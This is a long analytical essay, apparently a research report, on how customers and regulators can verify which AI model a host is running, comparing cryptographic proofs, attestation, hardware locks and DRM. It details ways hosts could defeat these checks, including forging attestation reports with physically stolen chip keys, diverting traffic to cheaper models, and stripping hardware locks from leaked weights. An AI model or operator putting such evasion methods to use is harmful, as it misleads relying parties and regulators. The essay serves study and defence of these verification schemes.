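With a cryptographic proof, the checker needs neither the weights nor a trusted machine to repeat the work. The host first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a hash tree. For a prompt x, a random seed r that the host didn't choose, and committed weights W, the host then proves that its answer y satisfies

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the exact calculation that the model is supposed to perform. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

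An old test for matrix multiplication shows how checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that AB = C, where A and B are square matrices with 5,000 rows. Computing AB the ordinary way takes 5,000³, or 125 billion, multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random vector v and compare A(Bv) with Cv, which takes 3 × 5,000², or 75 million. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems use related random checks on the whole calculation, and combine them with commitments so that the checker doesn't have to hold the matrices.

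Until recently, this took too long to be useful for large models. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens from a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, now reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, prompt and answer together, in a minute and a half on one GPU. Solberg compares this with zkLLM, an earlier system, and FlashProve, a recent one from Anthropic:

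| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16,384 | 398 seconds |

Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Proofs on ordinary processors remain slow even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, took almost nine minutes with only 16 tokens.

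Sable's proof of a 4,096-token sequence costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Solberg's own serving program, and about 90 times as long as with a faster standard one. Proving 1% of requests at 50 times their cost would add 50% to the computing bill, compared with about 0.3% for re-running the same requests.

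The proof also covers a slightly different model from the original. Because floating-point results can vary, Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic in which every rounding step has one correct result. The converted Qwen2.5 and the original give the same most likely token only 86% of the time. On two standard tests, converted versions of the newer Qwen3 models score within two percentage points of the originals. The proof applies only if the host serves the converted version to customers, and a regulator that had approved the original might want to test the model again.

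Sable is meant for open-weight models because it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg, whose system competes with it, its proof checks only one token by default. It also doesn't check random picks. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, describes proofs that hide the weights and let the host keep its normal serving software. The main result took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that this version reveals nothing was unfinished.

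*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) found that a proof over private weights can be valid even if a full-sized model didn't do the work.

Other proofs need less computation but give less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. Checking a single path can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

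### What these methods and attestation can each do

A customer can test an open-weight model statistically today without asking the host for anything, whereas attestation requires a host that has suitable hardware and chooses to provide the evidence. Customers of closed models have difficulty with both methods, because Ansari's survey found no documented confidential inference from OpenAI or Anthropic, and outsiders have no copy of the weights for comparison. The developer, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, could run the comparison for them. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer avoid sharing the weights, which may be one reason for Anthropic's interest. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to that model.

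Statistical tests and recomputation can also detect faults that attestation would miss, such as compiler bugs like Anthropic's in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues' method detected simulated bugs. The checker must use software without the same bug, or it will reproduce the error and find a match. A cryptographic proof shows only that the host followed the specified calculation, so it can't reveal a mistake in the specification.

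None of these methods depends on the signing key in the host's chip, so a host that stole the key couldn't make a substitute model's answers match a re-run of the approved model. The relying party instead has to trust the logs and the checker's machine or, if the method uses a proof, the cryptography and the program that verifies the proof.

With attestation, the customer's software can withhold a prompt from a machine that fails the check, whereas an audit finds a substituted answer only after the customer has received it. Attestation also covers every request, and Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of a few per cent on a well-tuned server. A statistical test can't show whether a particular answer came from the right model, and recomputation can show this only for the answers in its sample. A full proof can show it for any answer, but takes dozens of times as much computation as producing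 the answer.

Only attestation, combined with a TEE, also keeps prompts and weights secret from the host. A host can give a valid proof for every answer and still read every prompt, and recomputation sends some of those prompts to a second machine. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest re-running the requests in a facility that would itself use confidential computing and attestation. The inspectors would still have to trust some chips, but far fewer, and those chips would be in a separate building set up for the purpose.

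## Where the comparison with digital rights management holds and where it fails

Even the schemes that re-run requests in a separate building rely on protected chips somewhere, so the history of DRM is relevant to nearly every way of checking which model is running. How much of that history applies depends on what the chip protects. Remote attestation can help keep a developer's weights secret and can show a relying party which weights a machine has loaded. The table compares each of these uses with protecting a film.

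| | Film under DRM | Secret weights on a customer's machine | Proof of which model is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme protects | The film | The weights | The truth of a statement about a machine |
| From whom | The viewer | The host | The host, or an intruder on its machines |
| Who holds the device | The viewer | The host | The host |
| Number of devices | Millions | Usually few, at known addresses | From one server to millions of phones |
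| Cost of one failure | Anyone may get a copy | Anyone may get a copy | Relying parties believe a false report |
| Remedy afterwards | Protect later films | Protect later models | Stop accepting the machine's reports |
| Law behind the scheme (US) | Copyright and a ban on circumvention | Contract and trade secrets, with copyright doubtful | Contract and regulation |

The sceptics' case is strongest on who holds the device. An AI host has sole physical control of its servers, as a viewer does of a disc player. All three schemes in the table depend on a key inside a chip and on the manufacturer that certified it.

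The two cases differ more in how many parties receive the protected material. A studio sells to a large number of customers it doesn't know, whereas a developer that licenses its weights to ten companies knows who they are and can inspect their premises.

The effect of devices outside the scheme also differs. Rohlf pointed out that export controls built into chips would give no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip had them, because buyers would use chips without them. But a customer who wants proof of a model's identity can refuse any machine that can't supply it, so older chips don't undermine the check, although a host can still use them for work it hides from the customer.

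### A leaked secret and a false report

Once somebody has copied a film or a set of weights, fixing the player or server doesn't retrieve the copy. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), a paper on controlling the use of models, points out that AI hardware protections do nothing to limit misuse after the weights have left the trusted platform.

A false report misleads people only while they accept it. If a host forges reports from March to June, and its customers then find out and reject its certificates, the forgery misleads nobody in July. It also doesn't make other hosts' reports false, though other hosts might copy the method. But the customers can't undo what they did based on the answers they received in those months, so the harm may continue after the deception ends.

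A simple model shows how far apart the two risks can be. Suppose that each of N hosts defeats its machine's protection at an average rate of λ times a year, and that relying parties take D years to discover each forgery and reject it. The chance that the weights have leaked after T years is

1 − e^(−λNT)

while the share of the time for which a given host's reports are false is roughly

λD

In an invented example with ten hosts, each host is successfully attacked once every hundred years on average, and each attack is discovered after a month. The chance of a leak within five years is then 39%, while each host's reports are false about 0.08% of the time, or seven hours a year on average. Adding hosts or years raises the chance of a leak but not the share of false reports.

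The advantage depends on D being short. If nobody looks for forgeries, a host could mislead its customers for years. Statistical tests and re-running requests can shorten D, because they can expose a forgery even when the host's attestation reports look perfect.

Proving which model is running also requires a secret, because the chip has to keep its signing key from the host. The history of digital rights management that sceptics cite therefore still applies to that key. But the model's weights don't have to be secret, and the check is easier when they are public.

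Checking identity and protecting a secret become harder to separate when a developer uses attestation to decide which machines may receive its decryption key. If the key server accepts one forged report, the host may get the key and decrypt the weights within minutes. Rejecting that machine the next day would end the failure if attestation were only checking identity, but it can't make the weights secret again.

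Fewer people can use a stolen model than a pirated film, because running a model of several hundred gigabytes takes a server that few people own. But someone with such a server could sell access to thousands of others, so a leak could seriously harm the developer even if it reached few people. The model will lose commercial value as newer ones overtake it, which limits the developer's loss but not necessarily the danger of misuse.

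### A public model in a supervised data centre

A health regulator might approve an open-weight model for advising patients, and a company might run it in a data centre that inspectors can enter. The regulator would want to know that the company hasn't replaced the approved model with a cheaper one.

The company can download the weights, so it has no reason to extract them and could gain only by lying about which weights it uses. Nearly everything the film industry learned about piracy is therefore irrelevant here, including its fear that one skilled person will supply copies to everyone else. The history of attacks on hardware still matters, as does the DVD makers' preference for weak protection.

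Supervised deployment has the least in common with DRM, partly because the operator has less freedom to tamper with the machines than a viewer has at home. Inspectors can seal the machines, and guards or cameras can make it risky to open one. An auditor can re-run a sample of the answers on a trusted machine without asking anyone for the weights. If someone finds a way to forge the chip's reports, the regulator can demand a repair or replacement and then resume checking.

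### A proprietary model on a customer's premises

Suppose a bank wants to run a developer's closed model in its own building so that its documents never leave. It could use Nvidia's reference design for attestation-gated key release, in which the bank runs the machine but can't read the weights.

The developer is then in the film studio's position. The bank, or one of its engineers, can work on the machine in private for years and needs to succeed only once. After that, the developer can withhold the keys to its next model, as Blu-ray's licensing body did with new films, but it can't recall the current one.

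Several parties may also need proof of which model the same machine is running. The bank may want evidence that the developer delivered the model it sold, and the bank's regulator may want evidence that the bank is using the version the regulator approved. The bank has no motive to deceive itself when it checks its own machine. Home viewers rarely needed to check their disc players this way. When the regulator checks, the bank is again the potential adversary, but a forged report would give the regulator false confidence for a time rather than expose a secret.

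The developer should expect its weights to face the same risk as a film protected by digital rights management, but from fewer attackers, who are easier to identify. The regulator can reduce its own risk by auditing more often. Advocates and sceptics can both be right about this machine if the advocates are talking about its ability to identify the model and the sceptics about its ability to keep the weights secret.

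### Making a stolen copy useless

Some researchers accept that weights will leak and try to make the leaked file work only on approved hardware, which is copy protection in the ordinary sense. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested several methods, which they divide into soft locks and hard locks.

A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other hardware. Chips differ in which shortcuts they support. Some can skip weights that equal zero, for example, so engineers speed a model up by pruning it, which means setting its least important weights to zero. To make a model that fails when someone prunes it, Clifford and colleagues trained it to minimise

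L₁ + λ(ε − L₂)²

where L₁ is the model's error at the approved setting, L₂ is its error at the forbidden one, and ε is a high target for that second error. (λ here sets how much weight the second term gets.) One small image classifier kept its accuracy of 93% at the approved setting but fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, when a quarter of its weights were pruned away.

A thief can get around this kind of lock by imitating the approved hardware in software, though this roughly halved the speed of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. A thief can also train the model further. For classifiers locked against 50% pruning, about five passes through the training data restored most of the accuracy, although locks against lighter pruning held up better. In some setups, adding random noise to the weights was enough to recover much of the performance. The method also failed between two 8-bit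 number formats, where it damaged the model on the approved hardware and made little further difference on the other.

A hard lock encrypts the weights with a key that the machine derives from its own physical behaviour. One version counts the clock cycles that a graphics processor takes to add numbers repeatedly. The result has at most 20 bits, and two different Nvidia cards gave the same count. For the researchers' small test model, trying one key took 1.3 seconds of processor time with their strongest form of encryption, so trying all of them would take

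2^20 × 1.3 seconds ≈ 16 days

on one processor, or a few hours on a hundred. A larger model would take longer to test for each key. Another version uses the pattern that a chip's memory happens to contain when it powers on. This has more than 256 bits and can differ from chip to chip, so guessing it isn't feasible.

But Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers who have physical access to the approved hardware. The bank in the earlier example has that access, and could measure its own chip's clock or read its memory pattern. Their locks are meant to stop an outsider who steals the file without the machine. They state that none of the locks provides security by itself, and recommend combining them with encryption and a TEE.

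Other papers take up similar ideas. In *Authority Backdoor* (2025), a classifier scored 94.13% when a signal specific to the approved hardware accompanied each image, and 6.02% without it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes a lock that keeps working after the owner updates the model. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using TEEs to license weights so that they can't move between devices. *Security and Real-time FPGA integration for Learned Image Compression* (2025) explicitly compares its scheme with Widevine, a DRM system for films and other media. In this scheme, the provider puts a different watermark, or hidden identifying pattern, in each client's weights and then encrypts them.

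The watermark may be the most useful part for a developer with only a few hosts. It can show which host a leaked copy came from, though it can't stop the leak. This helps a developer that can end a large contract more than it helps a streaming company with millions of subscribers. Customers can't use any of these locks to check which model answered a request, because the locks restrict where a model will work and don't produce evidence for a remote party.

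### A model on a phone

Phones look much more like disc players, because a maker sells millions of them and can't supervise the owners. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for phones and other small devices that come with a language model installed. The check is meant to guard against someone in the supply chain, such as a reseller, replacing the maker's model with another.

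The secure area built into a typical phone chip has only 10 to 32 megabytes of memory, far too little for a language model. Passing the whole model through it in pieces made each token take, on average, about six to seven times as long. AttestLLM instead runs the model in the ordinary part of the phone and spot-checks it from a larger protected area:

1. Before the sale, the maker adjusts the weights slightly. Each layer of the model then turns certain stored inputs into outputs that encode a secret string of bits, on average 20 per layer.
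2. While the model is in use, a timer in the protected area demands a few randomly chosen layers after every 100 tokens.
3. The protected area copies those layers, runs the stored inputs through them, and compares the resulting bits with the secret string.
4. If even one bit is wrong, it resets the device.

A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, also monitors the model's memory. This is meant to stop a reseller from submitting the approved model for checking while using another to answer the user.

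Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters on an Arm processor running Android. Every marked model passed and every unmarked one failed. The check increased the time per token by 8 to 9% and barely affected the models' accuracy.

The random sampling catches large changes more reliably than small ones. If a model has M layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and each round checks k, the chance of escaping r rounds is

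[C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 36 layers, 4 checked in each round and 10 rounds, an attacker who has altered 4 layers escapes only about 0.7% of the time. The same formula gives 31% for an attacker who has altered just one. The hypervisor should detect changes made while the model is running, but this depends on the attacker not controlling it.

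The tests of AttestLLM assume that the operating system is trustworthy and that nobody can tamper with the protected area. They therefore provide little evidence about how it would withstand an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time, the attacker who matters most in the history of DRM. AttestLLM is also a local check, which determines whether the phone may keep running the model. It doesn't send a signed report to anyone, so a distant customer or regulator would need remote attestation as well.

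Each phone has to hide the stored inputs and the secret bits, because someone who extracted them could try to build another model that passes the check. Zhang and colleagues describe the bits as specific to a device, which should confine the damage to one phone. But they used a server with four graphics processors to embed the bits, and repeating that for every phone in a large production run could be expensive. A maker that saved money by using the same bits across a product line would recreate the "break once, break everywhere" weakness named by Biddle and colleagues.

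Even then, people would be spreading a method for running other models on phones. This could matter a great deal to the maker, but it wouldn't force anyone else to use a substituted model. A buyer who only wants to know whether a reseller has tampered with the phone is still better off with the check.

### The weaker legal protection for weights

DRM relies on law as well as technology. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking the access controls on copyrighted works and making tools to do so. A developer may have trouble using this law to protect a model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that copyright probably doesn't cover most models' weights.

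There are two main arguments that American copyright does not protect model weights. The first is that copyright requires a human author, and a training program sets the individual weights, even though people choose the data and the method. The second is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are largely functional, since they determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

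Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled computer programs, which are also long strings of numbers that no person wrote directly but are protected by copyright. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not translated from human-written text in the same way. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, because developers generally don't own that data and much of the selection is automatic. Claiming that a model contains copies of protected works would also help the authors who are suing AI companies. All of this is a legal prediction that a court might reject.

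If Henderson and Lemley are right, an attacker who decrypts weights on a customer's server may not violate Section 1201, because the encrypted weights would not be a copyrighted work. They mainly discuss models' outputs and openly released weights, which usually have no technical protection to break. A developer with encrypted weights might argue that the same package contains its serving software, which is more likely to have copyright protection. That argument could help against someone who breaks the encryption, but much less against someone who later receives the weights alone and runs them with other software.

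Contracts leave a similar gap because they bind only those who agreed to them. The bank's licence can forbid it to copy the weights, but it doesn't bind a thief. Trade secret law may help against a thief, though it permits reverse engineering, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard terms could take that right away. The developer of a leaked model may therefore be worse off than a film studio, which can use copyright against a stranger who copies its film.

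Proof of identity requires much less legal support. A host that promises one model and serves another has broken its promise, whether or not anyone owns the weights. A regulator can also require truthful reports as a condition of a licence. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures decide which uses of AI to restrict, rather than companies through their private terms, and a law against false attestation would fit that approach.

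### Owners' control when the owner serves the public

Schoen objected that attestation would let companies turn away people who had changed the software on their own computers. Whether that objection applies to AI depends on who owns the machine and who is asking for the attestation.

Technology associated with DRM has already been used to protect users' privacy. Signal's *Technology preview* explains that Intel's SGX was originally designed for DRM, with a protected area on the customer's computer that a media company could check. Signal, a messaging service, chose to "invert the traditional SGX relationship" by putting the protected area on its own server. People could then find out which of their contacts used Signal without showing the company their address books. According to The Register's *Signal taps up Intel's SGX to (hopefully) stop contacts falling into hackers* (2017), the protection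 was also meant to hold if police seized the server and kept it running. Gizmodo remarked on the irony of using SGX for privacy when critics had called it a dangerous route to unbreakable DRM.

Schoen's objection has little force against attestation by a company that sells answers from a named model. Like Signal, the company has made a claim to people who can't inspect its machines, and attestation gives them some power to check that claim. The company can no longer deceive them about its software, but it can still change the software and report the change. Shops own their scales too, and inspectors test them because customers rely on the weight.

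The comparison with digital rights management is much stronger on a phone. Zhang and colleagues count running an unapproved model on the maker's hardware as a threat, and the protected area can't distinguish a dishonest reseller from an owner who prefers a different model. It would reset the phone in both cases. A maker could instead warn the owner and let them accept the change, which would still expose a reseller's substitution.

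The bank falls somewhere in between. It owes its regulator a true account of the model it uses, but the developer could abuse its power over the decryption key by demanding a particular brand of chip, or by refusing to release the key to a rival's serving software that was just as secure. Bechtold's proposal to keep reports truthful and regulate what companies do with them seems better suited to this problem than an override. Clifford and colleagues also acknowledge that tying models to particular hardware could exclude people with limited resources. Requiring attestation from anyone who runs a model, including hobbyists running open models at home, would have the same effect with less justification.

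### Evidence that would change the comparison

The most informative evidence about identity checks would be how long relying parties keep accepting hardware after someone has broken it. CyberLink's disc player kept accepting outdated firmware. If AI customers kept accepting broken hardware because new servers were expensive, false reports could continue for years, and the distinction between a forgery and a leak would matter much less. The comparison with DRM would be weaker if customers rejected broken hardware promptly and audits found forgeries quickly. Evidence that each forgery needed its own laboratory work would also weaken the comparison, while a cheap tool that any host could use would strengthen it.

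The best test of whether weights can be kept secret would be to leave a valuable model on customers' premises for several years while skilled teams tried to extract it. The absence of a public leak wouldn't prove that the weights had stayed secret, because a company or state that stole a model might prefer to use it quietly, whereas film pirates usually share what they take. Tests of AttestLLM and the hardware locks would also be more informative if the attackers had physical possession of the approved device, since both studies excluded much of what such an attacker could do.

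The legal comparison would be closer if courts held that copyright covers model weights. Developers could then bring the same kinds of claims as film studios, including against strangers who received a leaked copy.

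## Whether the evidence can be trusted when the host holds the machine

An attestation report can be trusted only if the key that signed it is secret, and that key sits in a chip in the host's building. Advocates and sceptics disagree most directly about whether the host can extract the key from the chip. The chip makers' documents set out which attacks the chips are supposed to withstand.

### What the makers leave out

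Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, which belongs to its reference design for running encrypted models on other companies' machines, is frank about the limits.

| What the design is meant to stop | What it doesn't protect against |
|---|---|
| The host's administrators reading the virtual machine's memory | Physical attack |
| Someone copying unencrypted weights from the disk | Side channels, such as timing or power use, that give away secrets |
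| Someone taking keys from the usual places where virtual machines store them | A malicious machine image from the model's developer |
| Someone attaching ordinary debugging or administration tools | Faulty serving code inside the protected area |
| | An application that logs what customers send |
| | A compromised administrator of attestation or key release |

The host can also switch the machine off or refuse to start it. Most of the exclusions concern software and people, and careful review can reduce those risks. Review helps less against physical attack, because the host has the machine and there may be nobody else watching.

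Nvidia's confidential mode works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and those companies make the same exception as Nvidia. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that neither company's protection covers sophisticated physical attacks, so users have to trust the place where the machine is kept.

In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers obtained attestation signing keys from current server processors, which also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

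Neither processor maker disputed the finding. Intel had responded to earlier work of this kind by saying that its memory encryption did not cover such attacks and that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the public catalogue entry for a recognised security flaw. It advised relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel took the same position on its newer server processors in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on 28 October. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025), published the same day, that it planned no mitigations.

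The makers sometimes fix a weakness that they have declared out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released updates as an extra layer of defence against a different attack that requires physical access, which it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. But that fault was in firmware, which a maker can replace. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, writes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that updates can't fix the weakness in memory encryption, which will last as long as the hardware does.

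The exclusion made sense for the product these companies were selling. A cloud customer worries about a curious administrator or another customer on the same server, but seldom expects the cloud company to take its own servers apart. Someone checking whether a host has swapped the model may have to expect the host to do that.

### What a stolen signing key can vouch for

A valid signature shows that someone with a key certified by the chip maker signed these measurements and this nonce. The relying party infers that the key is still inside the chip and that the chip took the measurements. Neither holds once the key has left the chip, because whoever has it can sign a report with any measurements, including those that commit to the approved weights, while running a different model on an unprotected computer.

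The other safeguards in the exchange depend on the same signature. A nonce stops a host from replaying an old report, but someone with the signing key can sign a new report for every challenge. Channel binding fails too, because the relying party learns from the report which public key to expect. When customers rely on attested software to have checked the GPUs, as Tinfoil's do, a forged processor report also gives them false evidence about the GPUs.

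The attestation report also doesn't reveal whether the machine is somewhere other than expected. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that it certifies the processor's model, its firmware version and the software it started, but not the processor's location.

A stolen key still has limits. It belongs to one machine, so it doesn't make other machines' reports false or open their memory.

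### A fleet of 10,000 machines

How much damage one stolen key does depends on which keys the verifier accepts. Suppose that a company runs an AI service on 10,000 machines, and that the chip maker has sold a million machines of the same type around the world. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing its key to a thief. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, a theft anywhere in the world can deceive it. The chance of at least one in a year is

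1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the verifier accepts only the company's 10,000 listed machines, only a theft from one of those matters:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The real difference is probably larger. An outsider who wants to deceive the first verifier can buy a machine of the right type and work on it in private, but to deceive the second, they need access to a machine in the company's building.

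The list protects much less against the company itself, which has all 10,000 machines to choose from. Suppose each machine can hold 200 conversations at once, or two million across the fleet, and the company diverts 10% of them to a cheaper model on unprotected servers. The company could sign reports for all 200,000 diverted conversations with one stolen key, and a customer checking alone would notice nothing.

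But every one of those reports would carry the same machine's identity. If customers' software sent the identities to a shared log, one machine would seem to be holding a thousand times as many conversations as it can. To keep each identity within its limit, the company would need

200,000 ÷ 200 = 1,000 keys

so the cost of cheating would rise from R + c to R + 1,000c, in the notation used earlier for the cost of defeating chips. A list of approved machines is therefore much more useful if somebody also counts how often each one appears.

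### Withdrawing keys and updating machines

A forger can use a stolen key until relying parties stop accepting it. Somebody has to discover the theft, the maker has to revoke the key's certificate, and each verifier has to fetch the updated revocation list. If these steps take 90, 7 and 30 days, the forger has 127 days. Fetching the list daily cuts the total to 98 days, and short-lived results such as Cohere's Intel tokens also help at this stage. Discovering the theft is the hardest step because the signature on a forged report is as valid as any other.

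Updates help when the fault is in software. On Intel's processors, the key that certifies a machine's reports depends partly on the version of its security software, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud*. An update therefore produces a new key, and a verifier that requires the new version will reject reports certified with the old key. But if the host used a physical attack that the update doesn't prevent, it can repeat the attack after the update.

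Gloria Z argues that relying parties should treat machines as insecure as soon as a fix for their firmware is released, but expects many companies to be slower. Companies earn little extra revenue from making a commercial product withstand extreme adversaries, so their staff may neglect updates or ignore revocations. As an adversary, Gloria Z would look for this complacency first.

Revocation also reduces the host's capacity. In the example, rejecting one machine removes 0.01% of the fleet, but rejecting every machine with the affected type of processor removes the whole fleet. Blu-ray's licensing body could revoke players without shutting down the studios. A regulator that distrusts a whole generation of server chips might have to shut down the service it is checking, so it would be under pressure to wait for replacements before revoking them.

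### Proving where a machine is

Since the makers assume that the machine is in safe hands, several groups want the evidence to show whose hands those are.

The simplest method is already in use. Each Intel processor of this kind has an identifier in its certificate, and Google has published a registry, limited to its own machines, where anyone can look up an identifier. Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in TEEs, has added this lookup to its verification software, so its customers can now tell whether a report came from one of Google's machines or from a machine that could be in someone's basement.

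Intel has designed a version for any hosting company, called a platform ownership endorsement. The machine's owner, or someone acting for the owner, signs a statement that the machine with a certain identity belongs to the owner. The verifier then compares that identity with the one in the attestation report. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by three Intel employees, defines the format.

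The draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's software makes each one last five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe an attack in which a dishonest operator takes an endorsed machine out of the data centre. The machine keeps producing acceptable evidence from its new location until the endorsement expires or the provider corrects its records.

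Adoption is at an early stage. The first release of Intel's tool only extracted machines' identities, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on the company's forum. The Ritual engineer knew of no equivalent for AMD's processors.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues go further in *Proof of Cloud*. Their design adds a second root of trust, which belongs to the data centre's owner:

1. The cloud company certifies a separate security chip in each server, or a software equivalent that it runs for each virtual machine.
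2. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor and the security chip each record measurements of its software.
3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce and asks for signed reports from both.
4. The verifier checks that the overlapping measurements agree, and that the processor's report contains a hash of the security chip's key. This should expose a host that combines a report from one machine with a report from another.

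A forger who has stolen a key from a processor elsewhere then also needs a matching report that leads back to the cloud company's certificate. When a customer rents a whole server, the design also checks the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel machines in Google's cloud. AMD's processors don't yet record the running software in enough detail for this design.

Rezabek and colleagues also proved mathematically that the design binds a workload to its location even if the host's software is malicious. But the proof assumes that the cloud company protects the machines physically and issues honest certificates. They defend this assumption by arguing that a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

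This is a good argument when three separate parties are involved. If a start-up serves an open model from machines in Google's data centres, the start-up may want to cheat, but it can't open the servers, and Google has little reason to help. The argument is much weaker if the cloud company serves the model itself, because the second root of trust would then belong to the party the customer wants to check.

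The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with a similar name, maintains a database of legitimate cloud hardware. At the level of the scheme operating when the Ritual engineer reviewed it, people confirmed that particular machines were under a particular provider's control. This doesn't depend on the provider's signature, but someone has to confirm every processor, and outsiders couldn't yet search the database.

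### Seals, inspections and a second host

These registers record where a machine was when somebody last checked. Seals can provide evidence of tampering between checks. If inspectors visit once a year, a broken seal is reason to doubt up to a year of that machine's reports, while an intact seal gives them some reason to accept the year's reports.

A seal can't show what happened before someone attached it. A host could extract the key from a new machine before inviting the inspectors. Intel's endorsement scheme offers a partial answer, because a factory reset gives the machine a new identity and makes earlier endorsements useless. Inspectors could watch the reset, seal the machine, and only then let the owner endorse the new identity. This works if the host extracted only a key tied to the old identity, and not a deeper secret that could be used to derive the new key.

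How far the evidence can be trusted also depends on the building where the machine is kept. Large cloud companies have guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. The Ritual engineer argues that a physical attack there is "loud" because it would take several people, any of whom might talk. A small host with one locked room and two loyal employees lacks these protections.

For an open-weight model, a relying party can also avoid depending on one host. It can send the same requests to several and compare the answers, allowing for rounding. Suppose that each of three hosts independently has a 20% chance of being dishonest. At least one is honest with a probability of

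1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

and its answers should differ from a cheat's. If the three also had to keep the weights secret, the chance that at least one of them was dishonest would be

1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

Adding hosts therefore makes substitution easier to detect and a leak more likely.

### The chip maker's keys, firmware and checking service

Every remedy so far assumes that the chip maker is honest and competent. A relying party has to trust that the maker created the signing keys properly and kept no copies that others could use, that the firmware reports what it measured, and that the chip in the server matches the maker's description.

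The relying party often trusts the maker to check the evidence too, as Cohere's customers do when they use Intel's or Nvidia's checking service. A relying party that checks the evidence itself doesn't need the service, but the keys and reference values still come from the maker. Cloud companies can add another closed layer. According to the Ritual engineer, Google publishes its start-up firmware without the source code, so outsiders can identify the program but can't easily learn everything it does. The engineer also says that Microsoft's attestation service requires customers to trust Microsoft's signature instead of checking a hardware claim themselves.

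In the June 2026 essay, Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem. This is the author's own view and not necessarily that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gloria Z argues, roughly, that users can't inspect the design, manufacture or supply of the chips that produce the evidence, so they end up trusting the chip maker instead of the host. Letting an auditor into the factory would only shift that trust to the auditor. The maker's power to certify false keys adds to the problem. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers based in one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

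The proposed solution is open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, use open designs. Gloria Z expects chip designs to become public the way encryption methods and the Linux kernel did, because parties that distrust one another all depend on them. If each chip also derived its key from its own physical variations, as in Rohlf's example, the maker would have no key to install or copy.

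Open designs would let many more people look for errors and backdoors, but somebody would still have to confirm that the finished chip matches the design, and Gloria Z concedes that manufacturing remains opaque. Openness also doesn't stop an owner from attacking a chip. In the 2025 finding, the researchers used physical access to extract the keys from closed chips, and publishing the design wouldn't by itself have prevented that.

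Auditability therefore seems to be the largest problem for rival states, which have reason to fear a backdoor in every chip. Physical access and slow revocation seem more urgent for a customer checking a commercial host, because a chip maker has little to gain from helping a start-up pass off a cheaper model. Gloria Z considers the security faults numerous but fixable.

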